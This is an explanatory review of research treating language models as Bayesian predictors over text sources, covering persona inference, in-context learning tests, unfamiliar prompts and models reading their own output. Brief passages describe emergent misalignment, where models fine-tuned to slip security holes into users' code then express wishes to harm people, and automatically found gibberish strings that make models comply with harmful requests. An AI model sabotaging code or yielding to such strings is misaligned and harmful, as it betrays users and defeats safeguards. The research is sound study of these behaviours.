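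The gain is largest when the training text mixes sources but each document comes from only one. Riechers and colleagues trained a transformer on two kinds of nonsense text, one mentioning only Mr. Dursley and the other only Mr. Wonka. At the first "Mr." in a document, the model could not predict which surname would follow. After one surname, it predicted the next with high confidence, because the first had identified the kind of text. Sources that use the same words at different rates, like the engineers and hobbyists, take more text to tell apart.

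How well a model predicts one source also depends on the other sources it has learned. Suppose the training sequences come from three equally common coins that land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, and the model is predicting tosses of the fair one. Before any tosses, it gives heads a probability of 0.5, which is right. After one head, it gives more weight to the 75% coin and raises the probability of heads to 0.58, so its expected loss rises from 0.693 to 0.707 nats. The expected loss keeps rising to about 0.726 nats after eight tosses, then starts to fall. With a very large number of different coins, the average excess loss after n tosses is about 1/(2n) nats. The transformers that Riechers and colleagues trained came close to these predicted curves.

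All this concerns text from the training distribution, and Riechers and colleagues leave other prompts to later work. "Learning" here means only that the loss falls as the context gets longer.

### Authors with beliefs

Jacob Andreas argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that language models sometimes infer partial representations of what a text's author believes, wants and intends, and that these representations then affect the text the model produces, much as a person's state of mind affects what they write.

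A prompt might read "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people believe rutabagas are sentient, so a model that predicted only what most people believe would continue the prompt badly. An accurate model has to predict what else someone with that belief would say.

Andreas studied a small version of the problem using an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets even where they conflict. Each article has one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles. A linear probe on the network's activations halfway through an article identified which of the three kinds of author wrote it 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network from its average state for the first kind of author, 89% of what it wrote fitted that kind of author's beliefs.

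The encyclopedia as a whole is inconsistent, and so is the network's output from one article to the next. Andreas therefore argues that one shouldn't expect a language model as a whole to have a belief about a disputed statement, and that the beliefs belong to the authors it models.

Andreas's best example from real text is a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and it classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

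Those results support both claims for simple traits. But it is much easier to infer whether someone liked a product than how educated or honest they are, and the encyclopedia has only three kinds of author, with sharply different beliefs. Prompting provides only weak evidence that models infer when a text was written. For example, GPT-4o continued passages from before the First World War in modern prose.

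### Fine-tuning as evidence about the author

Fine-tuning provides stronger evidence that a model infers when the writer lived. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were in the 19th century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. Bird names are linked to the number of states only by the writer's date, so the model seems to have shifted its estimate of that date.

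Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it isn't literally conditioning on a prompt. But training only has to make the examples more probable, and shifting the inferred author to the 19th century does this for every bird name at once. That may be a smaller change than learning each name separately.

Marks and colleagues extend this idea to AI assistants in their persona selection model. A language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this account is right, training on a response should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

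Their main example is emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned models to slip security holes into code that users had asked for, and the models also produced text expressing a wish to harm people. On this account, this happens because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. The effect goes away if the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, because a helpful person would also write it when asked.

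This explanation depends on who writes such code. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so one could argue that the fine-tuning should have produced a careless assistant rather than a malicious one. Suppose one author in a thousand is malicious, and each faulty file is twice as probable from a malicious author as from a careless one. Ten files would then make the odds about even. But if each file were equally probable from either author, no number of files would shift the odds. Nobody measured this ratio in the training text beforehand, so emergent misalignment is consistent with the persona selection model but doesn't strictly test it. The bird names are better evidence, since few modern writers use them.

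Studies of models' internals also support the account. Wang and colleagues found a feature (a recurring pattern in the activations) in GPT-4o that controls much of the emergent misalignment and is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from pretraining may simply be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones.

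They also discuss behaviour that doesn't look like any plausible character:

- Models that are good at mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself.
- Some strings of near-gibberish, which researchers find by automated search, make models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse.

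Marks and colleagues reply that a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a scientist who gets it wrong. They think the model is simulating the Assistant in these cases, but badly. They add that the gibberish comes from a search for strings that make the reply open with something like "Sure, here's". After that opening, a compliant reply is the probable continuation for any character.

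The reply is reasonable for arithmetic slips, but if human-like behaviour supports the account and strange behaviour counts as poor simulation, it is hard to see what would count against the account. Marks and colleagues do say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a hidden message, would count against it.

### Is this Bayesian inference?

The mixture formula describes an ideal predictor. Researchers dispute whether real models come close enough to it to be called Bayesian. The main evidence that they don't comes from *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024).

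Their test applies to data whose order doesn't matter, such as repeated tosses of one coin. Suppose a model has seen some tosses and gives a probability for heads on the next one. It then generates some further tosses itself and gives a second probability. Averaged over many runs, the second probability should equal the first, because tosses the model made up contain no new information about the coin. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

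A Bayesian who starts with every coin bias equally likely and sees three heads in four tosses gives heads a probability of 4/6 on the next toss. If the Bayesian then imagines that toss, the probability becomes 5/7 after an imagined head and 4/7 after an imagined tail. The weighted average is 4/6 × 5/7 + 2/6 × 4/7, which is still 4/6.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. Most models passed when they were given 50 coin tosses and generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were much more common when the models generated 100 more. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about symptoms and disease. The researchers conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

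Some drift over long runs is unsurprising, as they acknowledge. If a model has a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each toss, it will do so in 22% of 25-toss runs and 63% of 100-toss runs. Post-training may also explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin task.

Falck and colleagues say that a model that fails the test isn't following any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning, which is too strong. Any language model's predictions are conditional probabilities under its own distribution over strings. Failing the test means that order matters under that distribution. Much of the training text contains lists where order matters, and people who make up coin tosses tend to alternate too often. A perfect Bayesian predictor of web text would give these sources some weight, so it could also fail the test. Falck and colleagues didn't check whether the models' drift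 resembles the drift in lists people write.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the order of examples affects the models' predictions and ask how much this adds to their loss. They prove that a model's average excess loss over a Bayesian predictor has two parts. One would remain even if the model's predictions were averaged over all orders, and the other comes from using a single order.

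They then measured the total for two Qwen2.5 models. After 256 tosses of a coin, the 7-billion-parameter model's loss was 0.020 bits per toss above the Bayesian loss, and the 14-billion-parameter model's was 0.011 above it. A predictor that gave heads a 58% chance on a fair coin would have an excess loss of about 0.020 bits per toss. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the simple frequencies so far, particularly after few examples. Unlike simple frequencies, the models gave some probability to outcomes that hadn't happened yet.

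Chlon and colleagues describe the models as competitive with Bayesian prediction, but that depends on the standard. By the formula from Riechers and colleagues, an ideal observer who has seen 256 tosses has an excess loss of only about 0.003 bits over someone who knows the coin's bias. The smaller model's excess is about seven times that. The gap was also larger on a harder task, continuing a series of number pairs that followed a noisy straight line, where the 7-billion-parameter model was still 0.131 bits worse than the Bayesian prediction after 100 pairs.

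Researchers who rely on the Bayesian account have begun to work around its failures. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025), for instance, encourages a model to generate data that doesn't depend on order and filters out data that breaks the Bayesian rules.

Two papers from 2026 start from this account. In *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) define a prompt's task ambiguity as one minus the posterior probability of the most likely task. "Albert Einstein was" is ambiguous because "German", "a physicist" and "wise" are all plausible continuations. In the forum example, the ambiguity falls from 0.44 after six tokens to 0.003 after twenty. They proved that the error caused by ambiguity shrinks exponentially as examples are added to the prompt, if each example points clearly to the right task and no task starts out far more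 probable than the others.

But their bound on the model's total error also includes a term for imperfect pretraining, which grows with the vocabulary size raised to the power of the document length plus two. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and ten-token documents, that term would drop below one only after training on roughly 10²⁴⁰ tokens. The theorem therefore explains why examples help an ideal predictor, but it provides no guarantee for a real one.

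Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, look for prompts that produce a certain kind of output by shifting the posterior over sources towards those most likely to produce it. They tested the method on small transformers trained on artificial mixtures, where the formula is nearly exact. It beat a standard prompt search in some tests and did worse in others. They hope to learn something about assistants this way, but haven't yet tried the method on one.

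### Recognising a source and learning a new task

In all these accounts, the model selects a source from those it learned in training. That seems different from learning something new from the prompt, and the three-coin example shows how one can happen without the other.

Suppose a model trained only on coins that land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time gets a long prompt of tosses from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If it follows the mixture formula exactly, it will assign almost all its probability to the fair coin, because 50% fits the tosses better than 75% does. Its prediction will therefore settle near 50%, however many more tosses it reads. A model trained on coins of every bias would get ever closer to 60%. Although it uses the same formula, we would naturally say that it has learned this coin's bias. Whether a mixture can learn therefore depends on how finely its sources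 cover the possibilities.

Like the three-coin model, the networks in the experiment by Xie and colleagues failed on concepts that were not in their training data. The researchers suggest that language models might do better by combining familiar parts in new ways, such as using a known sentence structure with an unfamiliar subject.

Copying also lets a model go beyond known sources. If a predictor's only possible sources are the Dursley text and the Wonka text, it should give no probability to any other surname, even after the prompt has mentioned Mr. Ferncastle five times. An induction head, which finds the last "Mr." and copies the word after it, would predict "Ferncastle" after the first mention. Riechers and colleagues expect that such mechanisms let models extend patterns to words that never appeared in them during training, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, the network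 would be applying a rule that training favoured because it identifies sources to a prompt that comes from none of the known ones.

When a large language model handles an unfamiliar-looking prompt, it is hard to tell whether the model learned the task on the spot or its training text included something similar, perhaps from an obscure website. An experimenter who designs an artificial language knows exactly which concepts the training text contained, but with web text, as Xie and colleagues point out, it is difficult to check whether a task was already there.

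## Prompts unlike any training document

Almost any long prompt is new to a model, in the sense that nobody has written exactly those words before. If a writer can choose between ten plausible tokens at each position, there are 10²⁰ plausible passages of 20 tokens, more than six million for each of the 15 trillion tokens in Apertus's pretraining run.

A prompt can be new to a model and still come from the same distribution as its training text. This kind of newness is harmless, and developers test models on it all the time. OpenAI tracks its models' loss on code that consists largely of passages they have never read, and the loss has kept falling. A low loss on such passages means that a model can predict new strings from that distribution.

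A prompt is strange if it is far less probable than ordinary passages of the same length. A tiny probability alone doesn't make it strange, because ordinary prose has one too. With about ten equally likely choices per token, a 100-token passage of ordinary prose has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar prompt

Some prompts combine familiar parts in a new way, such as a bridge inspection report in rhyming couplets. A large model's training text includes many inspection reports and many poems, but perhaps no inspection reports in verse.

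Other prompts are readable, but no source in the training data would be likely to produce them. An example is a laboratory log, with times to the millisecond, of a steel ball that rises whenever someone lets go of it. This result doesn't appear in real logs, and fantasy novels don't usually have columns of measurements.

The third kind of prompt barely resembles text. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses short strings of characters from several scripts, with no clear request. Other researchers search automatically for strings that produce a chosen output. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) cite the prompt "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect". It makes several models more likely to explain how stars form than a plain question does.

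### Why equal losses allow different answers

The divergence between a training distribution p and a model q can be split up by prompt:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(prompt) × (divergence between their next-token predictions after that prompt)

The sum runs over every possible opening of a document. If p(prompt) is zero, that prompt's term is zero however much the two predictions disagree. Reizinger and colleagues use this idea to prove that the loss can't identify a unique model. In their experiment with a's and b's, the three models' losses ranged only from 0.0199 to 0.0223, but the models balanced the letters after anywhere from zero to 83% of rule-breaking prompts, depending on the model.

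Their proof for prompts that are merely very improbable starts with a predictor that learns tasks from examples in its prompt, and constructs an altered copy. The copy differs only in its predictions after a list of n examples with a separator after each one, where the two most probable answers trade places. Its top answer after such a list is always wrong, but the change raises its loss by at most a constant times the probability of such a list. That probability shrinks exponentially as n grows, because every separator has to fall in exactly the right place. If each has at most a 10% chance of doing so, the change adds less than a ten-billionth of a nat to the loss for lists of ten examples.

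The proof shows that such a copy exists, not that training would produce one. The result of training depends partly on the type of network. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with several designs. A transformer balanced the letters after 66% of rule-breaking prompts, an older recurrent network after 38%, and Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer, after 30%. Random output would balance them 15% of the time. The transformer did best despite having a slightly higher loss than the other two (0.022 against 0.019).

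Mészáros and colleagues also propose how an ideal predictor should handle an impossible prompt. It should consider every computable set of next-token rules, keep those that fit the training text, and give more weight to those with shorter programs. Enough data eventually outweighs the preference for short programs on ordinary prompts, but never on impossible ones, because the remaining rules fit the data equally well and still disagree there. Predictions for impossible prompts therefore depend on that preference, and on the programming language chosen to measure program length.

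### Three hypotheses

According to the likeliest-document hypothesis, a model infers which document, among the kinds it knows, is most likely to contain the prompt, then continues that document. It would therefore continue a prompt full of mistakes with more mistakes.

On the average-prediction hypothesis, a model given a strange prompt outputs whatever would have the lowest loss without access to the prompt. For a single token, that prediction matches the overall frequencies of words. Different strange prompts should therefore lead to similar outputs.

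Under the local-pattern hypothesis, the model relies on the last few tokens and on any repetition it can copy. So changing the last token should affect its prediction a great deal, and changing a distant one very little.

| Prompt | Likeliest document | Average prediction | Local patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection report in verse | More verse about the bridge | Common words, with no bridge and no rhyme | Fluent phrases that soon lose the rhyme |
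| Log of a rising ball | A hoax, a story or a note about a faulty sensor | Common words | Another line in the same layout |
| Characters from mixed scripts | A corrupted file or a puzzle | Common words | The last few characters, repeated |

The likeliest-document hypothesis extends the corpus or collection reading to strange prompts. If either of the other two hypotheses is right about some prompt, none of the four readings describes the model well on that prompt, because its predictions no longer track any source.

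### New combinations

Suppose a model must handle 20 subjects and 20 literary forms. If it learns subjects and forms separately, it has 40 things to learn and can handle all 400 pairs. If it instead learns each pair as a unit, nothing it has learned helps it with a new pair.

Experiments with images suggest that networks often come closer to learning pairs of concepts than to learning each concept separately. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that accuracy fell by 27–95% on unseen combinations of familiar concepts. More data of the same kind didn't fix this, but a greater variety of concepts helped. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) tested CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, on images of two objects. CLIP's accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with how strongly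 the two words were associated in the training captions, even when both objects were common. Accuracy differed by 14% between the most and least strongly associated pairs.

Recent work on transformers also stresses variety in training. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) tests them on tasks such as translating sentences into a simple command language, with some combinations held out of training. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) examines how well the training tasks cover the component operations. Web text is highly varied, so a large language model should handle new combinations better than a network trained on a small artificial dataset. This fits the likeliest-document hypothesis only if the hypothesis allows the model to assemble a document from known parts, which the simple mixture formula doesn't.

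Tasks with common and rare versions give more direct evidence about language models. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 messages in a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12, though neither is harder in principle. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but turned the same message into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the shift was 12.

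The wrong answer has the right first letter and the comma in the right place, so it isn't an average prediction. It looks more like a document in which somebody decodes a cipher and gets a sensible sentence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) describes similar failures in models that write out their reasoning. Their performance dropped sharply when the task, length or format differed from the training data, and their faulty reasoning tended to reproduce familiar patterns and templates.

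### Improbable text and impossible recordings

Hubinger and colleagues imagine showing a recording with subtle violations of the laws of physics to a model that can also process video. They suggest the model might take the recording for a scene from an animated film.

A clip that shows something falling upwards is probably animated. Suppose 5% of clips are animated, and 1% of those show something falling upwards. Perhaps one in ten million real clips appears to show the same thing, because of editing or a faulty camera. The odds are then 0.05 × 0.01 to 0.95 × 0.0000001, or about 5,300 to 1 in favour of animation. The model should therefore predict a joke or a change of scene next, and it has no reason to work out what else would be true if gravity were different.

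On the world reading, the recording is a true description, so the model would have to revise its physics. On the corpus reading, the model would treat the recording as a film. The same is true on the collection reading, because such a recording would still most likely have been collected as a film. On the matching-stream reading, the recording could also come from somewhere with different physical laws, if those laws were simple enough to have a reasonable prior probability.

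Adding evidence that a strange premise isn't fiction, such as reports from several reliable sources, may not make the model treat it as real. The evidence shifts probability from fiction to the remaining explanations, and one of those may be more likely than the premise being true. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model could decide that a very unlikely observation is a prompt somebody wrote to get a prediction out of it. The model might then continue by extending the prompt.

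The paper proposes two ways to avoid inconsistent recordings but doesn't test them. A second AI could generate a more convincing recording, though the predictor might detect this and start predicting that AI's output instead of the world. Or the prompt could include only a statement that a second AI had found a dog in a picture, so that no flawed picture is needed.

The cipher experiments come closest to a test with text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden message was a probable sentence, and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. The input was gibberish in both cases, so its strangeness can't explain the gap. McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern when GPT-4 reversed lists of words. It was correct 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it wasn't. The probability of the input affected accuracy less than the probability of the output did.

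One would expect this from a predictor that weighs the evidence in the prompt against its prior. Suppose the model decodes the cipher imperfectly, so the ciphertext favours the right word over a more natural one by only 50 to 1, while the natural word is 1,000 times as probable in that sentence. Combining the two makes the natural word 20 times as probable as the right one.

OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, did better, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the message was. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. GPT-4 and o1 are both old assistant models, so we can infer little from these results about what current models can do. The results do support the likeliest-document hypothesis for improbable text.

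There is some evidence that base models follow local patterns instead. In the sentences about parking tickets, they seemed to favour "the brake" because it suits the topic, although a model that had inferred any sensible document would have avoided it. So a strange but readable prompt may lead a model to infer an odd document in one case and to follow word associations in another.

### Strings that barely resemble text

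The average-prediction hypothesis comes mainly from research on image classifiers. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy or rotated pictures. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions moved towards a constant close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a model of the coin sentences, that constant would be 70% heads.

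They also found a likely mechanism. A trained layer responds strongly to the kinds of signal that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce other signals, which shrink as they pass through the network, so the network's built-in constants end up determining most of the output. Those constants are close to the best constant prediction.

Only one of the eight datasets was text, and its networks classified product reviews rather than predicting tokens. The pattern also failed for adversarial inputs, which researchers search for in order to fool a network. Machine-generated prompts come from the same sort of search, so they may be an exception too.

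In the follow-up on language models, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the answers to questions outside the model's knowledge were always B or C, in equal proportion, while the answers to the rest were spread evenly over A to D. On new questions that it couldn't answer, the model moved towards half B and half C. This is an average over the unfamiliar examples alone, so the model must have distinguished unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. The likeliest-document hypothesis would predict the same result, and these questions were also readable.

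Nearly empty prompts should show what a model writes by default. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) found that this varies by model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time, while Qwen models often produced multiple-choice questions. These outputs look like draws from each model's own mix of documents rather than average words. But a nearly empty prompt only gives the model little information. It isn't unlike the training data, since every document begins with no text before it.

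The best test on base models uses prompts that had zero probability in training. A tokenizer always splits a given word the same way, so if its vocabulary has a token for "cat", the word never appears in training as c, a, t. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave models ordinary English split into single characters. The text looks normal to a person, but its token sequence never occurred in training.

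The base version of Llama 3.1 still repeated a word it was given 90.8% of the time. When asked to pick the real misspelling from a pair that also contained a correctly spelled but oddly split word, it scored 48.2%, no better than guessing. It apparently treated the odd splits as misspellings and then produced misspellings itself. When asked for a recipe for guests, a base model replied with phrases such as "haviin gauests at your hoome". At most 32% of the words in the base models' answers were on a list of common English words.

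This result strongly supports the likeliest-document hypothesis. The model could interpret the misspelled text, but treated it as the work of a writer who can't spell and continued in that style. Fine-tuning on conversations fixed this only when a template separated the request from the reply. Without the template, the share of common words fell from 79% to 7%. Presumably the template marks the reply as written by someone else, so its spelling doesn't have to match the request's.

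Machine-generated prompts tend to rely on local patterns. Rakotonirina and colleagues searched for ten-token prompts that made Pythia, a base model, produce a given continuation, and analysed 208 of them. They could delete about a fifth of the tokens without changing the output. Of the remaining tokens, 76.4% could be replaced with at least one other token, also without changing the output. But replacing the last token nearly always ruined the continuation. Most neighbouring pairs of tokens in these prompts never occur in Pythia's training text, but the pair formed by the last token and the first word of the continuation is about as common as pairs in ordinary writing.

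Earlier tokens still contributed something. One prompt contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended with "they", and the model continued "attack the body's own tissues". The continuation follows grammatically from "they", but its topic comes from the earlier words. It is unclear how much these prompts differ from ordinary ones. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) suggests that models have developed a separate internal pathway for them, while Rakotonirina and colleagues saw some of the same effects when they altered ordinary prompts.

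Because the search kept only strings that led to fluent text, it doesn't show what usually follows gibberish. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* used mixed-script strings that weren't chosen to produce fluent text, but its examples are a selection of extreme responses. In them, models often wrote that the prompt was unreadable, and even that they should stop or ask for clarification, but kept going. Some invented a task, as the likeliest-document hypothesis would suggest. Others repeated a single form until they reached the length limit, which looks like the continuation of a local pattern, although by then nearly all the text in the model's context was its own output.

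## When a predictor reads its own output

A language model reads its own output whenever it writes, and the repetitive replies to gibberish are an extreme case of this. To generate text, a program runs the model on the prompt, draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the prompt and repeats. After a few hundred tokens, most of what the model reads is its own output, and nothing in a base model's input marks which tokens came from a person.

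Under the mixture formula, every token is evidence about who is writing, including tokens the model drew at random. For example, a post on the bridge forum starts with a 10% chance of coming from an engineer. If the model draws "deflection", which engineers are ten times as likely to write, that chance rises to 53%, and the rest of the post will probably read like an engineer's.

This is how it should work. A perfect predictor that wrote thousands of posts would write 10% of them in an engineer's voice, the same share as on the forum, and nobody could tell its posts from real ones. Problems start when the text has to match something outside itself, or when the predictor isn't perfect.

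### Guessing which box holds the prize

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was in it. The prize is equally often in either box, so the model gives each choice a probability of one half. It also learns that the opened box always contains the prize.

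Now the model has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is. It draws "box 1" at random, then predicts the contents. In the records, a prize always follows the choice of a box, so the model assigns probability 1 to a prize, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion because the model treats its own guess as evidence about the prize, when only a choice by someone who knew the answer would be evidence.

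This can happen even if the expert sometimes opens the wrong box. Here are the figures if the expert opens the right box 90% of the time and the model picks box 1 at random.

| How the model treats its choice | Probability of a prize in box 1 | Average cost of predicting the contents (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| As the expert's | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| As its own guess | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Statisticians call the calculation in the bottom row an intervention. The predictor doesn't treat its own choice as evidence about where the prize is, although it would treat the same choice by the expert as evidence. It can still learn from the result of its choice. If box 1 turns out to contain the frog, the prize must be in box 2.

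This calculation requires information about which tokens the model generated and what the expert knew when choosing, and the text may contain neither. This isn't a problem if the prompt includes the prize's location, because both calculations then give the same answer.

No record shows the perfect expert opening a box with a frog in it, so a prompt in which a frog has been found is another case where the loss doesn't determine the model's prediction.

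Conversations can go wrong in the same way. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction to tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. A person's statement about what's on a menu is good evidence because the person has usually read it.

Whether the model has made a mistake depends on what it is supposed to predict. If it is supposed to predict text like its training documents, it is right to be certain of a prize, because documents in which somebody opens box 1 go on to mention one. The same certainty is a mistake as a prediction about the world, because half the time the box contains a frog.

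### Good predictions and bad samples

Even a very good predictor can produce text that looks nothing like its training data. Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, imagines adding a token to a model's vocabulary that never occurs in the training text. The altered model gives this token a 1% probability at every step, which raises its loss on real text by only 0.01 nats per token. But when the model generates 1,000 tokens, the new token has a 99.996% chance of appearing at least once. After that, the model could do anything, such as repeating the token forever, without raising its loss further, because real text never contains the token.

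Training would normally remove such a habit, since dropping it lowers the loss. In Greenblatt's other example, the failure doesn't raise the loss. Suppose every document starts with a 30-token code, which is a cryptographic hash of the 30 random tokens that follow it. Such a hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A model that writes from left to right has to produce the code first and then, as with the factoring prompt, can't find a continuation that matches it.

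Checking the match is easy, though. A model could compute the hash of the second 30 tokens to distinguish real documents, which pass the check, from its own, which fail. If it behaved normally only on the real documents, its loss would be the same as if it behaved normally on both kinds.

Greenblatt notes that the argument applies only to imperfect models, which include all real ones. Models sometimes get stuck in loops that are very rare in human writing, but Greenblatt isn't confident that the argument explains this.

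### When any continuation is correct

Hubinger and colleagues worry about what happens if a model works out that it is reading its own text. The obvious prediction for the next token is then the model's own next output, and any such prediction comes true.

Suppose a model completes "The coin landed on" by sampling from its own prediction, which gives "heads" a probability of q. Heads then comes up with probability q, so the prediction is perfectly calibrated whether q is 50%, 70% or 100%. The average loss equals the entropy of the prediction, which is 0.69 nats at 50%, 0.61 at 70% and zero at 100%. Rewarding low loss on self-generated text would therefore favor a model that always produces the same output.

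Pretraining on human text gives no such reward, because the model never reads its own output. Hubinger and colleagues worry about how the model generalises. They want it to continue any input as if that input had appeared on the internet, but are unsure whether training produces this behaviour.

They also doubt that developers can keep a model from detecting generated text. To pass as real, generated text has to be right in every respect, while a detector needs to find only one flaw, and some properties, such as the factors of a very large number, are much easier to check than to produce. They accept that the opposite is true of some problems. They expect developers to deal with this for commercial reasons, since a model that treats any continuation as correct is useless.

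### Confidence after its own words

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs in a model's uncertainty that it recognizes its own output. They had five assistant models, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, answer the same 20 questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?". Each model then read all the answers, and the researchers measured the average entropy of its next-token predictions. Entropy is zero when a model is certain of the next token.

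Llama's predictions were more certain on its own answers than on anyone else's. The gap was largest when the answers appeared in the assistant's turn of a conversation, but it remained when they appeared in the user's turn or with no conversation format. Each of the other four models was also most certain on its own text, which rules out the explanation that Llama's answers are simply easy to predict.

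The base version of Llama showed almost no such gap, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because the base model was reading the assistant version's answers, not its own. In a better test, the researchers took OLMo-3, a model with 32 billion parameters, at four stages of training and had each version read its own output and the other models' answers.

| Training so far | Entropy on its own text, in the assistant's turn | Entropy on its own text, elsewhere |
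|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | About the same as on others' | About the same as on others' |
| Plus fine-tuning on example responses | Lower | Higher |
| Plus training on preferred and rejected answers | Lower | Lower |
| Plus reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

G. and Lindsey were surprised to find that the gap appears before the model gets any training on its own output. The gap also grows with model size. Assistant models with about 2 billion parameters had essentially no gap, while those with about 70 billion had a gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token.

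"Recognition" may be too strong a word for some of this. A model's own text is unsurprising to it because the text is drawn from the model's own predictions, and even base Llama becomes more certain after a run of unsurprising tokens. When the researchers made it favour its most likely tokens, its entropy fell steadily as it wrote. A good predictor of human text might also become more certain after such a run, because a document that has been easy to predict so far probably comes from a predictable source.

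The researchers found a representation of surprise inside the assistant version of Llama, and pushing the activations towards higher surprise made the model less certain. But surprise can't fully explain the model's certainty, because at the start of a reply in a conversation, the assistant's entropy fell even after tokens that were exactly as surprising as its predictions implied. This didn't happen on web text.

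So far, Hubinger and colleagues' worry hasn't come true for base models. The entropy of these models shows no sign that they treat their own text differently, although a model could recognise its text without becoming more certain. Assistant models do become more certain, as expected from the coin calculation, but their answers remain sensible. G. and Lindsey tested models well behind the current ones on simple questions, and they didn't test agents, whose input mixes their own writing with files and search results.

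### Asking the model whether it wrote something

Assistants also seem to decide what to write about before they start. When G. and Lindsey asked 50 times for a food of the model's choice, assistant Llama mostly chose the same foods, while base Llama varied more. When the researchers began the assistant's answer with "Haggis is", its predictions for the rest of the answer were less certain than when the user had asked about haggis.

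They then told the model that someone might have written the beginning of its answer, and asked whether this had happened. It often answered correctly. To find out how, they replaced the network's stored representation of the request for any food with its representation of a request to describe haggis. The model then stopped reporting that someone else had written "Haggis is". In all eight subjects they tried, they could also make the model report that someone else had written an opening that it had written itself.

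The model therefore seems to compare its answer with a stored intention. It does this only when it is about to report, since the swap worked even after the whole answer was finished. The information that changed the report was also entirely outside the representations of surprise and entropy. A model's certainty and its explicit report evidently come from different mechanisms, so an experiment can't substitute one for the other.

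This helps explain why models' explicit reports are unreliable in published studies. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) showed a small assistant model single texts and asked whether it had written them. It correctly distinguished its own text from human text 52–66% of the time, depending on the type of text, while the base model scored 49–50%. How predictable a text was to the assistant would have been a good clue, but the assistant's answers hardly depended on it. Given pairs of texts trimmed to the same length, the assistant could still distinguish its own writing from a human's, but mostly not from other assistants'.

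Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, asked ten assistant models which of the ten had written a passage. The models were right 10–11% of the time, about the same as guessing. When asked only whether they had written a passage themselves, they averaged 82% on short passages and 72% on long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no".

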